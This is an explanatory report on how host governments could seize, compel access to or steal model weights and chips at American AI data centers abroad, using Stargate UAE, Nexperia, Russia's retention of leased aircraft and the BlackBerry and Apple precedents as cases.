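# Seizure, espionage and theft of model weights by host governments at AI training sites abroad

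## What a training site abroad exposes, and to whom

To train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a company runs text, code and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it goes. The largest training data centers draw as much electricity as a city. Since about 2024, American companies have planned large AI data centers in other countries, especially in the Gulf. Researchers who spoke to the newsletter Transformer in late 2024 attributed this to a "power crunch" in the United States. By one forecast, AI data centers would need 130 gigawatts more worldwide by 2030, while total American generation would grow by perhaps 30 gigawatts. Gulf governments could build power plants quickly and had money to invest.

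The developer is the company that trains a model and owns the result. Its home state is where it has its headquarters, and the host state is where the data center stands. Training abroad puts the developer's property and people within reach of the host state's police, courts and intelligence services. This risk is separate from the permits and safety rules that companies usually weigh when they choose a site. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND and Konstantin Pilz, who studies semiconductors, both expected security to be harder abroad, though neither estimated by how much. Mahmood told Transformer that he expected models to be "significantly harder to adequately secure". Pilz thought theft by China would become "a lot easier", partly because American agencies have less power to investigate and prevent it in another country.

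### What sits in the building

The most valuable thing at a training site is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. During a run, the training software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that often include the extra data needed to resume training. Someone who steals a checkpoint with that data can continue the run. The site also exposes the chips, the training data, the engineers, technicians, guards and contractors who work there, and the training code, which contains methods the developer may never have published.

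A government can take chips and buildings, but the developer would almost certainly notice. If it copies files such as weights, checkpoints, code or data, the developer still has its own copy and may never find out. A government can also recruit or pressure people, usually to get at the files.

A chip's portability matters less when a host state seizes it than in ordinary theft, because the state can use the chip where it is. Smugglers can carry off standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal, according to Brookings' scoping paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026).

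How much of this a site holds depends on its workload. A site running frontier training, which is meant to produce one of the most capable models of its time, holds nearly all of it: checkpoints, the full training code, the data, and perhaps engineers who understand how the parts fit together. The model is also unreleased, so a thief gets something no customer has yet. Research computing, the many smaller experiments developers run to find better methods, may involve no single file worth stealing, but a thief could learn from the code and results how the developer hopes to improve its next model. Brookings groups research computing with training as the work whose facilities carry the greatest strategic risks.

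A site that only serves users needs less on hand than a training site. It must hold finished weights and the software to run them, and it processes users' conversations. The developer can choose which model to send, and can wait until that model is no longer its best. Still, weights copied from a serving site run just as well as weights copied from a training site. A promise to do only inference (running a finished model) keeps checkpoints and training code out of the host state's reach, but the host state could still take the weights.

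### Stargate UAE and its owners

The best-known case is Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). According to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers (updated 18 November 2026), the Emirati AI company G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, is the user. Epoch AI projects that in early 2028 the cluster will have 1,000 megawatts of power for computing equipment and computing capacity equal to about 2.02 million Nvidia H100 chips, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion.

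An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed. Chips differ a good deal from one generation to the next, so analysts convert them all into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same arithmetic per second. Epoch AI's own totals show the conversion rate:

4.00 × 10²¹ operations per second ÷ 2.021 × 10⁶ H100-equivalents ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power based on operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. It is not a count of physical chips, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for training. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to supply 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,270 per megawatt, and the remaining 800 megawatts to supply about 2,210 per megawatt, evidently because it assumes the later buildings will have better chips.

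At least five parties have some control over the Stargate UAE site or an interest in it, and a hostile third state may be a sixth. The operator, the company that runs the data center or its cloud service, does not have to be the developer or the owner of the chips. The roles overlap at this site, where G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on mohamedbinzayed.ae, the Emirati president's official website.

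| Party | At Stargate UAE | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Police, courts and control of the territory |
| Home state | United States | Legal authority over OpenAI and Oracle |
| Developer | OpenAI | The model weights |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle | Day-to-day control of the machines |
| Chip owner | Probably G42 | Title to the hardware |
| Hostile third state | Iran or China | No rights there, but a reason to attack or steal |

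The table makes the host state and the chip owner look more separate than they are. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. If G42 owns the chips, the UAE could deny OpenAI their use without expropriation, the permanent taking of foreign-owned property by a state. G42 would only have to stop honouring its contract. OpenAI would lose computing capacity it had counted on, though probably not $37.9 billion of its own hardware. But the arrangement also gives the host state easier access to the site, because a chip owner has ordinary reasons to send people into the building, and this one answers to the state's top security official.

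### Is it running, and will OpenAI train there?

It is hard to establish whether the site is running. The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Epoch AI's November entry estimates that current power is 0 megawatts and that the first two buildings will open around 1 December. The latest satellite image it used, from 16 November 2025, shows the two buildings partly complete, and Epoch AI based the opening date on a similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, which was itself more than a year behind schedule. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported in August 2026 that the site was already starting to come online in phases, but that claim was second-hand. Epoch AI's figure deserves more trust because its reasoning can be checked, but nobody in either case had observed working chips.

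The plans around the cluster have also changed. In September 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters story in which six people said the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt campus after Iranian strikes on data centers in the region. Four of them expected a network of sites spread across the country. The first phase was to go ahead with some added protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Five days later *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian news agency's version of a Financial Times report, reported that OpenAI had paused plans to lease a huge data center in the UAE. Even if it had, OpenAI kept its ties to the country. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in early November that OpenAI had signed a series of new agreements in Abu Dhabi, and two weeks later Epoch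 AI still listed OpenAI as the cluster's user.

OpenAI's published account of the project, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, does not mention training. It describes supplying computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, to as much as half the world's population. That means serving users, who notice delay, whereas training is far less tied to a location. The Emirati announcement likewise promised "low latency inferencing". One of OpenAI's stated principles for its partnerships with foreign governments is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Its practice so far is consistent with that principle, since it trained its GPT-5.5 model in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*.

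So serving looks like the main purpose, but this is not a commitment. A rule about the *most* advanced infrastructure allows a large training cluster abroad, provided a larger one exists at home. The hardware would not prevent training either, since the Abilene site trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 systems and the partners chose the newer GB300 for Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI already runs models inside the UAE. When it launched this service in August, business customers who wanted their requests processed in the country could use only GPT-5.2, though the newer GPT-5.6 existed. By late November they could use the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not name the data center. It may well not be Stargate UAE, since Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reports that the company stores Emirati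 customers' data at Microsoft's sites in the country. But a chip cannot run a model without its weights, so the weights of fairly recent OpenAI models are now on Emirati territory in some form, whatever happens to Stargate UAE. OpenAI may have delayed GPT-5.6 there out of caution or merely for engineering reasons. Either way, a developer can evidently hold a newer model back from a foreign site, and OpenAI says it will review the risks of each new model before deploying it.

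### Two governments with a claim

International law gives more than one government a claim to regulate such a site. Under the territorial principle, a state may exercise authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may exercise authority over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. At Stargate UAE, the territorial principle gives the UAE a claim over everything on the site, while the nationality principle gives the United States a claim over OpenAI and Oracle. Both principles place G42, an Emirati company, under Emirati authority.

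*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a government's claim from its control. Whether a government can obtain data or shut down a workload depends on its power to enforce, how far the company cooperates, and agreements between states. If the host and home states gave contradictory orders, the host state would have officers at the site, while the company's executives and headquarters would be within the home state's reach.

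Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a foreign operator creates such an overlap. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries during 2024, using an AI search tool and then checking the entries by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. For each project, they recorded who ran the data center or provided its cloud service. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects reported to involve AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value and almost none of the AI value, though the researchers think public data understate the Chinese figures.

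The 48% figure is rough. It uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, which is inaccurate wherever construction costs differ or large buyers get discounts. No operator was identified for 53% of projects, representing 36% of value. Without those projects, American companies would account for about three quarters of the value. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE, whose projected cost equals about a tenth of the total investment in the dataset.

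American operators give Washington leverage, as Richardson and colleagues say, but they do not cancel the host state's territorial claim. For a developer worried about its host, the 48% is the share of foreign capacity over which two governments could make conflicting demands. Capacity in the United States raises no such conflict, and there is a lot of it. Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm that Richardson and colleagues cite, puts 54% of the world's computing capacity there. That figure covers data centers of every kind, so the share for AI chips alone could be quite different.

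### The risks, sorted

Brookings divides the risks of overseas sites into four classes. The first is compromise of the site's assets, which includes theft of weights or other intellectual property, sabotage, and covert access that lets someone watch or manipulate an AI system. The second is host-state jurisdiction, since even close allies have laws that can compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The third, long-term dependency, is the slowest to appear. Once a developer has invested billions in a country and cannot cheaply leave, the host state gains leverage that it can use in an unrelated dispute. The fourth is physical vulnerability, above all to attack by third states, and Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee safety from such attacks.

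Brookings lists these risks without giving probabilities, and plans to judge their likelihood and severity in later papers. It expects both to vary with the operator's nationality, the workload, and how closely the host state's aims match American ones. Stargate UAE looks relatively well placed on the first two, since its operators are American and its workload seems to be mostly inference. Dependency is harder to dismiss, because it requires no hostile act and increases as more buildings are added.

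A host state that decided to act against a developer would have four channels. Seizure means taking control of the chips or the facility, whether permanently or under emergency powers. Compelled access is a legal order that makes a company hand over data, keys or entry to its systems. Infiltration means placing or recruiting an insider, a person with legitimate access who uses it for someone else. Copying the weights means stealing the model itself, over a network or directly from the machines. The channels can overlap, since the state may use an insider or a legal order to copy the weights.

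## Taking the chips and the building

A host state has several legal ways to take control of a training site without owning it. They differ in who loses control, what the government must pay and how much warning anyone gets.

### From an export ban to expropriation

The mildest measure is a ban on re-exporting equipment. The government decrees which goods may not leave the country, and customs officers enforce the decree from the day it takes effect. The owner keeps its title and the operator can keep running the machines, but neither can take them abroad. An aircraft can fly out before a ban takes effect if the airline cooperates, but technicians would need weeks to disconnect, pack and ship a large cluster. A host state could therefore probably wait until removal began before imposing a ban.

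Requisition is the temporary taking or use of property under emergency or defense powers. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, "with or without compensation". The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers can make the regulations without Parliament's prior approval, but the regulations lapse if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. They otherwise expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones. British ministers did not use the Act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sweden's requisition law of 1978, the *förfogandelag*, applies automatically if the country is at war, and the government can activate it when war threatens. It covers both buildings and movable property, and the state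 must pay.

A state can requisition property with little paperwork. Under a Dutch requisition bill of 1961–62, in the papers of the Dutch parliament (the Staten-Generaal), the state takes a right of use by a written order that describes what the right includes. The owner and any tenant get a copy, so a developer renting space in a data center might learn of the requisition from the order itself.

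State-supervised management leaves the company in place but gives officials a veto over what it does. The Dutch Goods Availability Act, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952), is an unusually clear example. The government had told the Staten-Generaal that it wanted a power between minor preparations for defense and outright requisition, where existing law offered little. As enacted, the law lets any minister, with the agreement of the minister of economic affairs, order a holder of goods not to alter them, move them or change how they are used without written permission. The minister can also order specific changes. The minister only has to judge the order necessary to keep goods available in case of war, danger of war or related circumstances, so it can be issued before any emergency. An order takes effect when an official hands it to the holder. The state owes compensation for any damage,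 and deliberate disobedience carries up to two years in prison.

The Act defines goods as all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. Nobody has tested whether this includes model weights. If it does, a minister could forbid a developer to delete a checkpoint or send it abroad, which would make the usual emergency plan of wiping the machines and leaving a crime. The Act also lets the minister's supervisors enter any site with police help, and obliges the staff of a company that disobeys to do the work needed to remedy the breach.

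Expropriation, the most severe form of seizure, transfers legal title. It usually starts with a law or decree, and the owner loses control when the state takes possession, which can happen long before the two sides agree on compensation. Article 21 of the UAE's constitution allows expropriation only for the public benefit, under a law, and with just compensation. Article 145 allows constitutional provisions to be suspended under martial law, so this protection is weakest in a crisis, when a government is most likely to want the chips. The owner may also have a claim for damages under an investment treaty.

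Legal severity is a poor guide to how much a developer would lose. If chips lose much of their value within two years, a two-year export ban costs their owner a large part of what expropriation would, and the host state can truthfully say that it has taken nobody's property.

### Nexperia

The Netherlands tried supervised management on Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2018. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the 1952 Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), this was the first use of that law.

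Karremans explained the order to parliament two weeks later, in a *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was allegedly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. For up to a year, the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's production or knowledge, according to *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). Ordinary production could continue. Later answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, confirm that Karremans had contacted the prime minister and several other ministers beforehand. He did not need a vote or a judge's approval. The order stayed secret for twelve days, until third parties disclosed it.

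The courts also intervened. The day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and put all the shares but one under an administrator. The court confirmed these measures in February 2026 and denied, in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, that they were expropriation. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares, but for now it has lost its voting majority. The judges left it control of one share so that it could attend meetings and receive information.

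China responded on 4 October 2025, before the public knew of the order, by requiring export licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. In a second *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), dated 19 November, Karremans explained that this hurt because Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines for cutting, packaging and testing. Customers ran short, and Honda was among the carmakers that stopped producing some models, according to The Republic (2026). Karremans suspended the order after fifty days, once China had begun granting licences, saying the suspension would help the diplomatic talks. Nexperia still had to report any transfers of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

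The court's measures and the damage both outlasted the minister's measures. AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reported that a Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $330 million) of Nexperia's assets. The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed officials say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect split from the group and that Wingtech controls them. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

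The Dutch intervention in Nexperia is comparable to a host state taking over a data center in its legal form and in its target, which included knowledge as well as equipment. But the Dutch had the head office within reach. A state that hosts an American developer's training site has only the outlying plant, with headquarters on another continent, and in that respect it resembles China. In China, the local managers kept the factories and ignored head office. The Dongguan plant had handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments before the dispute. By September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), it was running again, after the Chinese arm had looked elsewhere for wafers.

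So whoever holds the plant and its staff can keep operating for at least a year against the wishes of the company's legal management. Whether a data center could be run this way depends on how easily its foreign inputs can be replaced. Many companies, in China as well as Europe, make simple transistor wafers, but very few companies can supply the most advanced AI chips.

### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

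Russia's retention of foreign-owned airliners is a closer parallel to a seizure of hardware. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The lessors treated the invasion as a default under their leases and demanded the aircraft back, but Government Resolution 311 prohibited their return, as EGA Legal's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims [2025] EWHC 1430* recounts. By 22 March the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, had announced that Russia had "already transferred almost 800 aircraft" and that they were staying, according to *Billions up in the air* by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper.

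Six groups of claims over 147 of those aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, reached London's High Court. Each lessor had one policy against war risks and another against all other risks, so the insurers disagreed about who had caused the loss. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government had kept them. On 11 June 2025, in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, Mr Justice Butcher held that the lessors had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect, and that the war-risks insurers were liable.

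The ruling is useful to anyone who owns chips abroad. The judge treated a ban on leaving, the mildest form of seizure, as a complete loss from its first day, although Russia had not taken title. The wording of the policies helped. One war-risks policy reproduced in the High Court's full judgment covers "confiscation, nationalisation, seizure, restraint, detention, appropriation" and requisition by any government, and a ban on leaving counts as restraint or detention. A data center owner whose policy covered only expropriation might recover nothing after an identical decree.

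The same policy let the insurers review the premium or the countries covered on seven days' notice, and cover ended if the policyholder refused the new terms. Such insurance protects against a sudden decree, but much less against a crisis that builds for a month, because the insurers can see it coming too.

The lessors waited 39 months from the date of loss for a judgment. AerCap, the largest lessor, won just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it had sought (Insurance Journal, 2026). Even that sum is uncertain, because the war-risks insurers obtained permission in March 2026 to appeal on all their main grounds (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*, 2026). One ground is that the aircraft were never a total loss, because the lessors still had more than a "mere chance" of recovering them. If the Court of Appeal accepts that argument, owners of equipment trapped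 by an export ban will find it harder to claim while a diplomatic settlement remains possible.

Like a data center's chips, the aircraft were costly foreign equipment that local companies already knew how to run and that needed parts from abroad. The state was also close to the operators. Savelyev had run Aeroflot, the largest airline, until 2020 and then chaired its board while serving as minister. Russia had a strong motive to keep the aircraft, since some airlines could hardly have flown without them. By the court's figures, lessors from the European Union, Britain and the United States owned 84 of the 108 aircraft at S7 and 50 of the 53 at Ural Airlines. A host state's motive to keep chips would likewise grow as its ministries, banks and hospitals came to depend on them.

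The comparison with jets is weaker on ownership, because OpenAI would have no hardware to claim for if G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE. A jet contains nothing like model weights, which can be worth more than the machine that holds them. Jets and chips also age differently, which affects the whole economics of seizure, since a ten-year-old airliner carries as many passengers as it did when new.

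### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts between a multinational company and its host country. Before a company builds a mine or an oil field, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot leave without losing its money. The host also needs the company less, since the project has proved viable and local staff have learned to run it. The government then reopens the deal and asks for more tax, more local ownership or, eventually, full ownership. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms become obsolete as the investment matures.

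Nobody can move a training site's land, halls, substations or cooling plant, and a developer that leaves must find replacement power elsewhere, which may take years. Brookings expects training clusters to be "costly and slow to reconstitute", and warns that the United States could end up making new security commitments to protect them. A host with that leverage could ask for cheaper computing or a share in the developer without having to seize anything.

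The chips are different because they age so quickly. The computing power used in frontier training runs has been doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate, a seized cluster that could complete a frontier run in three months would need twelve months for a frontier run one year later, and four years for one two years later. Over the 39 months that the lessors waited for judgment, the computing power of a frontier run would have grown by a factor of about 90. Even for ordinary work, old chips use a site's power less efficiently. Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE imply that the chips in the later buildings will deliver about 74 percent more computing per megawatt than those in the first.

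A host that wants to stay near the frontier therefore needs new chips from abroad every year or two, and that need restores some of the company's bargaining power. Vernon's curve becomes something like a sawtooth. The host's position is strongest just after a large shipment, when the chips are most valuable and the developer has the most to lose. It weakens as the chips age and the host starts to want the next generation. A cautious developer would ship in small batches, so that the chips the host held were never worth more to it than future deliveries.

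I don't think a developer should rely too heavily on this restraint, because it works only while the host expects more shipments.

When the Russian government issued its ban, lessors were already demanding their aircraft back, so it had no future leases to protect. Similarly, a home state that cuts off chip supplies during a dispute may remove the host's main reason not to seize the chips already there.

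### What a seizing state could do with the chips

A state that seized a site would have little trouble powering it, since it regulates or owns the grid. Staffing it would be harder, because foreign engineers would probably leave. A law like the Dutch one can oblige people to work, but it cannot make them work well. A modest local team could keep a finished model running for users, but a frontier training run needs people who can keep tens of thousands of chips working in step for months, and far fewer people have that experience.

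The software already on the machines would keep working, at least for a while. The state would have the drivers and libraries but would get no more bug fixes or security updates, so the cluster would become easier for others to break into. The state could also keep running the existing firmware, the low-level code inside the chip, but could not replace it with its own, because Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has cryptographically signed.

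A state that seized the chips would run short of parts gradually. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If all 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. Many such faults clear after a restart, so the true rate is surely lower. A state could also strip some machines to repair others. A parts embargo might not put seized equipment out of use. Most of the aircraft Russia kept were still there and carrying passengers more than three years later, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

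Resale is the remaining option. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, so a black market of that size could absorb a seized cluster, though not discreetly. The GB300 systems planned for Abu Dhabi come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips, which only a buyer with a suitable building could use unmodified.

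A seized cluster would give a state several years of useful computing for running models and perhaps one year of training near the frontier. That is worth having in a war or after a complete break with the United States, but it looks like a bad trade for a government that still hopes to buy the next generation of chips.

### Tracking chips and switching them off

Seizure would look like an even worse trade if the owner could disable the chips remotely. People often confuse remote disabling with location verification, which is much closer to existing.

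Location verification usually relies on timing. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a chip answers within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. Someone can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but they can't make it seem closer as long as its signing key is safe.

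In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also accepts periodic on-site audits as one method, so the chips might never have to send a signal. In mid-November, senators were considering the bill and two other chip-security measures for the annual defense bill.

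The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

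Even if tracking chips is feasible, it does little against a host state that seizes them in place. The chips would still be in the approved building and would pass every location check. Tracking would help only if the state tried to move or sell them.

Disabling the chips is the feature that would matter, but a seizing state can block a shutdown command by cutting the site's connection to the outside world. Designers have therefore proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new signed licence. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

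Ansari reviewed the literature in April 2026 and found no working prototype of such on-chip controls. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. If chipmakers had started that month, the controls would have become common between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. That standard is sensible for treaty inspectors but nearly useless against seizure, because the owner already knows who has the chips and the state has years to work on them in a laboratory.

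Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, but the engineering point is fair, because one stolen key or one flaw could stop hospitals and laboratories along with the seized cluster. Supporters of the Chip Security Act do not ask for a kill switch either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as forbidding them, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

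Buyers have their own reasons to object. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. A friendly government could have the same worry. If G42 pays for the chips in Abu Dhabi, a licence that must be renewed regularly by someone in the United States would protect OpenAI from the UAE, but it would also let Washington turn off computing that Emirati ministries and companies use every day. The more a host relies on the site for its own services, the less willing it will be to buy chips on those terms.

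## Legal orders to hand over access

A host state that wants the model rather than the chips can leave the cluster running and order someone to give it access. The state loses much less this way than by seizing the site. The site keeps serving its customers, the next shipment of chips may still arrive, and if the order is secret, the developer's investors and customers may never learn of it.

### From the ministry to the server room

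Britain publishes its rules in unusual detail. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the ability to carry out later surveillance warrants. The notice does not itself require the company to hand over any particular file. The home secretary must consider the notice necessary, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the home secretary can then ask the head commissioner to decide. In some other countries, a telecoms regulator or a security service can issue an access order without involving a judge.

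The British power applies to telecommunications and postal operators. The Act defines these broadly, but it is unclear whether a company that rents out AI chips would count. A chatbot service seems closer to meeting the definition than a training cluster.

The risk to a developer depends heavily on which company receives the order. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati authorities could order OpenAI, Oracle or G42 to hand over access. OpenAI could hand over everything, including weights it keeps in the United States, but most of its people and money are beyond Emirati reach. G42 is entirely within reach, but if it only owns the chips, it can offer little more than the hardware and a way into the building. Oracle is somewhere in between, since a cloud operator's administrators can usually get into the storage and the systems that manage the machines. Neither G42's nor Oracle's access would yield readable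 weights if the developer encrypts them and keeps the keys outside the host country. Otherwise the cloud operator is probably the best target, because it has both useful access and local staff.

A company that receives an order may have to keep it secret. Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, neither the company nor its employees may disclose a notice's existence or contents without the home secretary's permission. Without that permission, a British data center company could not lawfully warn the developer whose model it was hosting about a notice.

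If a company refuses to comply with a notice, the home secretary can ask a court for an injunction, and anyone who defies the injunction risks a fine or prison for contempt. A notice may bind companies outside the United Kingdom and require them to act abroad, but it would be harder to enforce against a company with no British staff or assets.

Other governments fine the company, suspend its licence or arrest its local staff. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice-president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages sought in a drug case. WhatsApp said it did not have the messages, and a judge released the executive the next day. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their stores, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. Threats to staff seem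 to work best when the company is able to comply, and a developer that keeps readable weights on site is clearly able to hand them over.

### BlackBerry in the Gulf and India

In 2010, BlackBerry phones sent encrypted email and messages through servers abroad owned by their Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM). The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India wanted their security agencies to be able to read this traffic. On 1 August, the UAE's telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October. Saudi Arabia told its mobile carriers to cut off BlackBerry Messenger within days, and India threatened to block the services at the end of August. The Gulf regulators put pressure on the carriers, which needed local licences, rather than on RIM.

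RIM's concessions depended on how its products were encrypted. On the corporate service, each customer held its own encryption keys, and RIM said it had no master key. The consumer version of Messenger used one key for all phones, so RIM could decrypt those messages. India eventually got access to consumer messages, and RIM put a server in Mumbai. By 2013 the Indian government had accepted an arrangement that excluded corporate email.

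Within days, Saudi Arabia let Messenger continue, amid reports that RIM would install servers there. The UAE announced on 8 October, three days before its deadline, that BlackBerry now complied with its rules. Neither side published the terms, so it is unclear how much RIM gave up. The UAE had its own reason to settle, since the ban would also have affected business travellers passing through Dubai.

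The threat of losing a whole market led RIM to give as much access as its technology allowed, but the design of its corporate service prevented it from giving more. An AI developer is usually in the same position as RIM's consumer business. It holds its own weights and must be able to decrypt them to train or run the model, so it cannot claim that only its customers have the key.

### Apple's Chinese accounts

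Apple lost control of user data in China without any public ultimatum. A cybersecurity law that took effect in June 2017 required many companies to store Chinese users' personal data inside the country. Apple argued unsuccessfully that the law should not cover iCloud, its online storage and backup service. On 28 February 2018, it transferred the iCloud accounts of users in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a provincial government. It also moved the accounts' encryption keys to China.

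Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had created no back door, but the service's terms gave both Apple and its Chinese partner access to users' stored data. Before the keys left the United States, Chinese police had to go through the American legal system to get the contents of an account. Afterwards they could use Chinese law against a company in China. Public evidence does not show how often they have done so.

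Apple assembled most of its iPhones in China and made a large share of its sales there, so it had much more to lose than an online storage service. Brookings warns about this dependency, and a developer with a large campus abroad would be similarly exposed.

A rule about where data must be stored and a local partner brought the keys within the Chinese government's reach, so it did not need to demand them. If G42 owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, the UAE already has the local partner, but it does not yet have a reason to expect unencrypted weights from G42.

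### Apple's British backups

Britain's dispute with Apple is closer to what an American developer might face from a friendly host. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The order would have applied to iCloud customers worldwide, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

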